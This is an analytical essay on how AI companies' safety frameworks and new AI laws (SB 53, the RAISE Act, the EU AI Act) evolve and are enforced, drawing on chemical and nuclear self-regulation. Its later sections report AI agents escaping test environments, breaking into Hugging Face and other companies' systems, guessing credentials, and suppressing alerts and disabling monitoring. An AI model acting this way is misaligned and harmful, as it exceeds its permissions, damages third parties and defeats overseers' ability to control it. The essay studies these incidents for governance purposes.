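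### Corrections, relaxations and one tightening

A revision can correct a mistake that a company found by using its rules, clarify the wording, or reduce what the company must do. Several revisions did more than one of these.

The best example of a correction is Anthropic's change to the safety buffer in its first policy. The policy required tests to give warning while a model was still a factor of six short of a dangerous ability in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the training method. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the tests had to give warning by 100. After a year, Anthropic reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that no available technique could predict it with confidence. Version 2.0 dropped the number and required rough estimates of how future models would perform.

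Version 2.0 also lengthened the interval between rounds of tests. This change came from experience with the framework too, but it reduced the company's obligations. The evidence that both changes came from experience is fairly good, since Anthropic disclosed the lapses that led to them.

Anthropic relaxed its security standard in May 2025 by excluding more kinds of insider. It reasoned that the weapons threat it worried about involved many people getting unfiltered answers, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through stolen weights. It added that few employees could steal a model. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic cited no test or incident showing that the old standard was wrong.

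OpenAI narrowed its framework in April 2025 by removing persuasion from the dangers it tracks, saying that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, pointing out that the highest threshold in the framework's first version had described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own beliefs. Such a danger could surely be severe. OpenAI could have made the same argument about definitions in 2023, so this was a relaxation too.

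The same revision also improved the framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the new version explains more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together, and welcomes its coverage of misaligned models used inside the company. But the review complains that the framework isn't much of a commitment, because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

Google DeepMind tightened its rules in April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, the new version raised the security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups. The new version also introduced a new set of capability levels to track. The analysis found the new section on governance thin and noted that the company still relied mainly on its own judgement.

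Anthropic reduced its protection against insiders, and Google DeepMind increased its own less than a year later. They may have had different kinds of insider in mind, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that companies' revisions reflect industry-wide lessons.

Even a single revision can be hard to classify, because it may strengthen a framework in one respect and relax it in another. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework requires the company to disclose when it has redacted a Risk Report, as its previous report already did. It also lets Anthropic limit the fully unredacted report to as few as 200 employees. Previously, all staff with ordinary clearance could read it.

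### A threshold that turned out to be ambiguous

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the clearest case of a problem found only after a rule was in force. In version 3.0, a model would reach the threshold by compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers soon noticed that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling the productivity of researchers. Doubling productivity might not double the rate of improvement, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of improvement.

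By July another ambiguity in the threshold had emerged. Suppose effective compute normally grows ninefold a year. Then other sources of progress slow, and it would grow only threefold without AI's help, but AI research tools keep it growing ninefold. Growing ninefold is the same as growing threefold twice, so AI has doubled the rate of progress relative to what it would otherwise have been, even though progress is no faster than before. Version 3.4 clarified that this wouldn't cross the threshold, because Anthropic wants the threshold to detect the beginning of runaway self-improvement. In this example, growth would have to reach about 81-fold a year to cross it.

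In its August Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR read the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

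On 9 November Anthropic published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, it disclosed that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts the progress the company expects as well as the progress it has observed.

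Ordinary readers spotted the first ambiguity soon after publication, and they might have spotted it just as quickly in a draft law. The second came up in later discussion, and legislators could easily have missed it. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define in practice. But companies learn from applying a rule whether or not it is compulsory. If the threshold had been a legal duty, Anthropic's staff would still have had to interpret it, and they would probably have run into the same question and taken it to a regulator.

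The voluntary policy did produce an answer faster, and it let Anthropic choose that answer. The company adopted the narrower reading one week before the date by which METR thought the threshold might have been crossed, which looks convenient. But the reading fits the threshold's purpose, and Anthropic later declared the threshold met without waiting for a current model to reach it. An outsider can't fully judge that decision, because Anthropic has kept some of its forecasts private. A regulator might have taken months to answer the same question, but it could have asked to see those forecasts.

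### What passed from company frameworks into law

Williams and Freund describe the frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Their claim is convincing for the American laws, which require companies to publish a type of document that Anthropic invented. It is less convincing for the AI Act itself, because negotiators settled its main terms only three months after Anthropic published the first framework. Company practice had more influence on the Act's Code of Practice, which drafters began writing in autumn 2024.

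| Practice in company frameworks | SB 53 and RAISE | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | Required | Full version goes to the AI Office; public summary where necessary |
| Setting capability thresholds | Required, but the company chooses them | Required as levels of risk, which the company defines |
| Protecting model weights | Company must describe how | Required |
| Using outside assessors | Company must describe how | Expected, with exceptions |
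| Explaining changes | Within 30 days | To the AI Office within five business days |
| Holding back a model whose risks are too high | Not required | Required, by the company's own criteria |

The most important omission from the American laws is a duty to hold back a dangerous model. SB 1047 and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed both contained one, but neither duty became law. In Europe, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all signed the Code, which commits them to go ahead only when they judge the risks acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its own promise to pause, but the Code's commitment still applies to it. That commitment is weaker than the old promise because the company defines "acceptable", although a regulator can question the definition.

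Some provisions became looser when they were written into law. Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a new version by the day that version takes effect, whereas the state laws allow companies another 30 days.

The law has also restored coverage of a risk that a company had dropped. The EU Code requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. In May 2026, 13 months after dropping persuasion from its voluntary framework, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on legal compliance, whose contents list includes levels of risk for harmful manipulation. OpenAI says its voluntary framework includes practices that go beyond the law, but the legal document covers more on this subject.

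Laws can also set a minimum pace for revision. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. OpenAI took 16 months to revise its voluntary framework, and 16 months later it had not replaced the second version.

### Writing laws that can change

Legislators can make laws less slow to improve, relative to voluntary frameworks, by choosing which parts of a rule to put in a statute. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares broad principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a duty to run a named test. Companies know what a specific rule requires and officials can enforce it easily, but it goes out of date and encourages companies to meet the requirement without attending to its purpose. A principle lasts longer and suits a regulator who doesn't yet know which behaviour would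 be safest, but it leaves companies less certain of what to do and takes much more work to enforce.

"From Principles to Rules: A Regulatory Approach for Frontier AI" recommends that regulation begin with principles, that regulators closely supervise how companies apply them, and that regulators urgently hire people able to do this. The law would probably become more specific as knowledge improved. This advice assumes that the risks are poorly understood, that safety practices are immature, and that the companies are best placed to improve them.

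Anthropic's policy has moved the other way, from specific rules to a broader standard. The first version had a sixfold buffer, a three-month interval and a rule that testers use one per cent of a model's training compute to draw out its abilities. The current one recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is low. A 2023 statute with those three numbers would have committed the industry to a buffer that nobody could measure, which is good evidence for starting with principles. But how demanding a duty to make a strong argument is depends on who judges the argument. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide. SB 53 follows half of Schuett and colleagues' advice, since it imposes broad duties but gives nobody the job of deciding whether a framework is adequate.

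The EU combines a broad duty in the Act with a detailed code that its drafters can revise without new legislation. This arrangement depends on the details being finished on time. The Code came out in July 2025, about two months late and only three weeks before the duties began. Late standards were also one reason for the proposal to postpone the rules on high-risk uses.

Legislators can also delegate particular decisions. The Commission can change the Act's computing threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. New York's new AI office can write rules to implement the RAISE Act. In California, only the legislature can change the definition of a frontier model, but from January 2027 the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update it.

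Delegation matters because a fixed computing threshold can go out of date. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 10^25 two years later. It would be just as dangerous but fall far below California's threshold. An official with delegated power could lower the threshold in a few months, while a department that can only advise would depend on legislators to act.

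An expiry date forces legislators to revisit a law. Since 1992, Congress has renewed the fees that drug companies pay for the review of new medicines every five years, and has used the renewals to revise how the reviews work. But expiry can also remove a law that few people want to lose. A US law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 because Congress was deadlocked over the budget. A safer design would let only the details expire. For example, the duty to test would be permanent, but the computing threshold would fall automatically after two years unless officials set a new one, so companies would want the review to happen on time.

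OpenAI now supports revising the law repeatedly. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments adopt safeguards on which there is already agreement, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as AI becomes more capable. This applies the argument for iteration to legislation, and the argument no longer requires a voluntary phase first.

### When AI changes faster than either

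Some people doubt that the comparison matters, because AI may now be advancing too fast for either companies or legislators to keep up. If AI progress doubled in speed, the four months between Anthropic's revisions would contain as much progress as eight months did before, and the 23 months that California took would contain as much as nearly four years did. Companies' lead over legislators would grow, but both would be further behind the technology.

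Recent events support part of this argument. OpenAI was not monitoring its models when they broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what they could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whom Constantin quotes. OpenAI then began, on 7 August, to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It had not yet announced that it was rewriting its framework. Its practice changed before the document did, so a quick revision may sometimes just record what a company is already doing.

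Anthropic also told investors that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration in its own development only afterwards. It said that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". By the time faster progress shows up in a benchmark, the research behind it is finished. Even a company with a simple procedure for revising its rules will be slow to revise them if it learns of a change late.

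Some rules become outdated faster than others, though. A list of tests or a computing threshold can be out of date within a year. A duty to report a break-in within 72 hours, protection for staff who raise concerns, and an inspector's right to see a company's forecasts should still make sense even if AI progress doubles in speed. Most of the rules that become outdated quickly are technical, and companies are good at revising those. Putting the longer-lasting rules in a statute would sacrifice very little flexibility, and these mostly cover who may see the evidence and who may act on it.

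Faster progress also makes it more useful to have an official who can act before the rules are updated. An official who can delay a release for three weeks needs staff who can examine the model in that time, but doesn't need to have predicted which ability would be dangerous. Hiring those staff may take longer than passing the law.

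## What legal penalties add, in other industries and under the first AI laws

Even an up-to-date rule may change little if companies expect no penalty for ignoring it. Other industries have run voluntary safety programmes for decades, some backed by a regulator, and researchers have measured how the programmes' members behaved. The record under AI law is much shorter. By early December 2026, it included a state lawsuit, a dispute over incident reports and a European Commission inquiry.

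### A chemical industry code without penalties

The American chemical industry started its Responsible Care programme in October 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and by 1990 only 14 per cent of the public viewed the industry favourably, down from 30 per cent a decade earlier. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required every member to adopt the programme's codes, which listed more than 100 management practices. But each company set its own targets, much as AI companies set their own thresholds, and graded itself once a year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

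In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using a federal inventory to which factories must report their toxic emissions. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

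Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the programme. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to the rest of their sector. This difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, although that test depends heavily on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The study found no sign that the programme made its members better, and it doesn't firmly show that the programme made them worse. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half in those years. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, but members did not.

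*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), a later study, tried harder to separate the programme's effect from differences between firms that joined and firms that did not. It covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger predicted whether a firm would join from the characteristics of its other plants, which should not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

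However, the same researchers estimated that membership of the programme reduced accidents by roughly 70 per cent, preventing about three per 100 plants each year. Their estimate, in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), used data on 2,963 plants. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If so, AI companies should be better at keeping voluntary promises about dangers to themselves, such as the theft of their models, than about dangers to everyone else.

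In 2005 the association began requiring outside certification instead of letting companies grade themselves. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited research he did with Lenox for helping the programme achieve its promise, though he is not a neutral judge of that. Certification made it harder for a company to belong in name only, but companies hire their own certifiers, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

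Nobody could run studies like these on frontier AI, because they needed more than a thousand firms and about a decade of legally required emissions reports. There are only about half a dozen leading AI developers, their products change completely within a decade, and there is no agreed unit of danger comparable to a pound of emissions weighted by toxicity. King and Lenox also warn that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen", because outsiders find it harder to tell careful members from careless ones once they have all adopted it. That risk is greater for AI companies, since outsiders have nothing like the emissions inventory to check a company's safety framework against.

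### Nuclear inspectors with a regulator behind them

Self-regulation seems to have worked much better in nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. Joseph Rees describes the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to the utilities' fear that one company's accident could close everyone's reactors. The institute graded each plant and showed the grades to the assembled chief executives once a year, so executives with badly run plants had to face their peers.

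The institute could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, the institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and one of those cases ended in a shutdown order. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, years of criticism from the institute had changed little. The commission closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

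Rees considered the institute highly successful, but his study covers only one industry. The commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from peer pressure.

AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, and an accident at one can hurt the rest. But nuclear utilities mostly didn't compete for customers, so a manager who shared a safety lesson or shut a reactor for repairs lost nothing to a rival. Reactors also changed slowly enough for inspectors to learn what a well-run plant looked like, and inspectors could count events such as unplanned shutdowns. AI evaluators have to work out what to measure while the models change.

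King concludes that effective programmes have outside pressure, from campaigners or the threat of regulation, as well as impartial checks and a forum for writing new rules. *Policing pollution*, an Australian Institute of Criminology study of Responsible Care, similarly suggests that most firms may comply voluntarily only if someone forces the minority of free riders to comply. The White House accord of September 2026 has a forum, since the companies plan to meet regularly, but it is weak on impartial checks and has no means of dealing with free riders.

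### Acting before the law does

Close regulatory oversight and explicit threats of sanctions can affect companies' voluntary commitments differently. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had committed to policing themselves under a federal policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. These facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions, or if they had a poor record of compliance.

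This is a warning about promises that politicians extract in a crisis, which a company may make just to end the pressure. It also suggests that routine inspection would make AI companies' own frameworks more effective. But inspectors of industrial plants have a great advantage because the law sets emission limits, while an inspector at an AI company would mostly have to compare the company's conduct with its own framework.

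*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains why companies might act before any law exists. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public but campaigning for it would cost 6. People would campaign, for a net gain of 4. If the industry first adopts safeguards worth 5, the law would add only another 5, which is less than the campaign would cost. The public ends up with 5 instead of 4, and the industry avoids a stricter law. Maxwell and colleagues also found that companies reduced toxic emissions more in states where membership of conservation groups was growing, which they treated as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely. Those states may also have differed in other ways.

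In the example, voluntary action that heads off a law leaves everyone better off, but only if the safeguards last. A chemical company that has installed new equipment has little reason to remove it, but an AI company can rewrite its framework in an afternoon. If it cut the safeguards from 5 to 1 after the campaign ended, the campaigners would have to start again, and a three-year campaign is a weak threat to an industry that releases new models every few months.

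### Incident reports and the research exemption

The first disputes under the EU's AI Act have been about its duty to report serious incidents. It isn't entirely clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a post on a training firm's site, says that OpenAI filed a report after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but doubts that the Act required it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

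OpenAI did not file a formal report about an earlier incident in May, when its models got out of their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company had filed no such report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*), and said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. If the threshold for reporting stays unclear, a company can decide for itself that an incident falls below it.

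The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and soon sent more than 30 AI providers requests for information about security, outside testing and how they monitor the use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews.

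By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Any investigation will have to address the Act's exemption for research. The Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a company puts a model on the market or into service, as quoted by Apollo Research. Both companies' agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. These tests may not meet that definition, because nobody intended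 the agents to leave the laboratory.

The Commission takes a broader view of the Act. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes it as saying that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. On this reading, the offence would be poor risk assessment, and the break-in would be evidence of it. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares there is no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market.

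Apollo Research argues for a middle position, in which the Act applies once a company starts using an AI system internally. That would probably not cover the research models in the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI was only testing. It could cover agents that OpenAI had deployed internally and that had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as the company disclosed in October.

The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the safety rules better, since a model can do serious damage before anyone sells it. But the wording of the exemption gives the companies a reasonable defence, and a court may have to decide which reading is right. Until then, regulators have clearer authority over models already on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that regulators could also check whether OpenAI and Anthropic had kept their promises under the Code of Practice,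 such as reassessing risks after a serious incident.

### California's case against OpenAI

SB 53 had been in force for eight months when the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but the watchdog said the company had failed to do so for its latest models, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, so the accusation has no legal effect unless his office takes it up.

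Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public its tests were under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies. The department argued in its announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public shouldn't bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices.

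OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. The objection to being singled out has some merit. Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins, and Google said in September that a Gemini model had guessed login credentials and entered three companies' systems during a test. But a state has to sue some company first, and Bonta's claim that OpenAI misled people depends on OpenAI's own statements.

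During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to the complaint. The company's detailed public account of the break-in did not include this figure. But Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas largely with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. These are one side's claims, and the number is hard to interpret because outsiders don't know what counted as losing control.

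The case may also take years. A California public nuisance suit over lead paint began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. A judge can order temporary changes much sooner, but would need to understand OpenAI's test environment well enough to choose them.

Four days earlier, nonprofits including Public Citizen had filed a much more ambitious suit in San Francisco, Claims Journal reported. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. They also rely on California's law against unfair business practices, and they cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Private plaintiffs under that law must show that they lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by showing that it spent staff time responding to the practice,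 so the nonprofits may meet it too. It will be much harder to persuade a judge to halt development without a statute that defines when models are too dangerous.

### Fines and the chance of being caught

How severe a maximum fine is depends on the company's revenue. The EU can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), while California can fine it up to $1 million per violation. The table compares these maximums for a company at SB 53's revenue threshold, a developer with revenue of $50 billion, and one with about Alphabet's 2025 revenue.

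| Annual revenue | Time needed to earn California's maximum for one violation | EU maximum |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 17.5 hours | €15 million |
| $50 billion | About 10 minutes | $1.5 billion |
| $400 billion | About 80 seconds | $12 billion |

Suppose the $50 billion developer could save $20 million by leaving some of its tests unmonitored. California's fine for a single violation wouldn't deter the company even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine would deter it if the chance of being caught and fined were above 1.3 per cent. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and if the company expected a tenth of it, the chance would have to be above 13 per cent.

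The chance of detection depends on the kind of violation. A break-in has a victim who may notice it, as when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. A shortened test or a generous reading of an ambiguous result has no obvious victim, so regulators will mostly learn of those from staff, auditors or the company itself. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that companies still decide how, when and what to report after AI agents break out.

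Regulators also need enough staff to read the information they receive. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers began, about one for each company that received the first requests for information. Hiring another 36 people might deter more violations than doubling the maximum fine, since few companies would expect to pay the maximum.

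Heavy fines for anything a company reports can also discourage reporting. The environmental policy that Short and Toffel studied deals with this by rewarding companies that come forward. An AI law could do the same. If the fine were $10 million for a reported incident and $200 million for a concealed one, reporting would lower a company's expected fine whenever the chance of discovery was above 5 per cent.

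A regulator can also restrict sales. If the $50 billion developer earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe, losing access to that market for three months would cost it $2.5 billion, more than the maximum fine. Pandit sees sales restrictions as one of the Act's strongest tools, but warns that a company can say it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. They also do little about an unreleased research model, since the developer isn't selling it.

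### Whether companies learn to promise less

A law like SB 53 could lead companies to promise less. OpenAI, for example, faces the Midas Project's accusation because it had committed to publishing particular risk assessments.

American privacy law has had this problem for decades. Since the late 1990s the Federal Trade Commission has taken action against companies that broke their own privacy policies, but no federal law sets a minimum level of protection for most businesses' policies. Many companies now write in their policies that they "may" share data with unnamed partners. Lawyers' caution probably explains part of this wording, but companies also wanted to use the data.

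The evidence from AI is thin so far. The most suggestive sign is that Anthropic and OpenAI both use separate documents to meet their legal duties, which lets them keep bolder promises in a document that SB 53 may not cover. The timing of the best-known retreats is weaker evidence. xAI replaced firm commitments with things it "may" do in August 2025, before SB 53 became law. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause eight weeks after the law took effect, but gave competition as its main reason, and Google DeepMind tightened its security standard two months later.

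OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). This is some evidence against a general retreat from binding rules, but a company can support stricter duties for the whole industry and still write its own promises more cautiously.

Researchers could test whether SB 53 is making companies cautious about what they promise by scoring each company's newest voluntary and legal documents against the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues used in 2025. If it is, scores should fall most on commitments that a court could easily check, such as running a named test before every release, while vague statements of principle should remain. With so few companies, one or two rewritten documents could still decide the result.

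Even if AI laws didn't enforce companies' promises, companies would still have an incentive to promise less, because Bonta is also using older consumer law against assurances that OpenAI gave voluntarily. The nonprofits' suit could similarly discourage executives from warning about AI, which would be a loss because those warnings are often the public's first sign of a problem. Legislators can reduce the incentive by setting minimum requirements that apply whatever a company has promised, as the EU's AI Act does.
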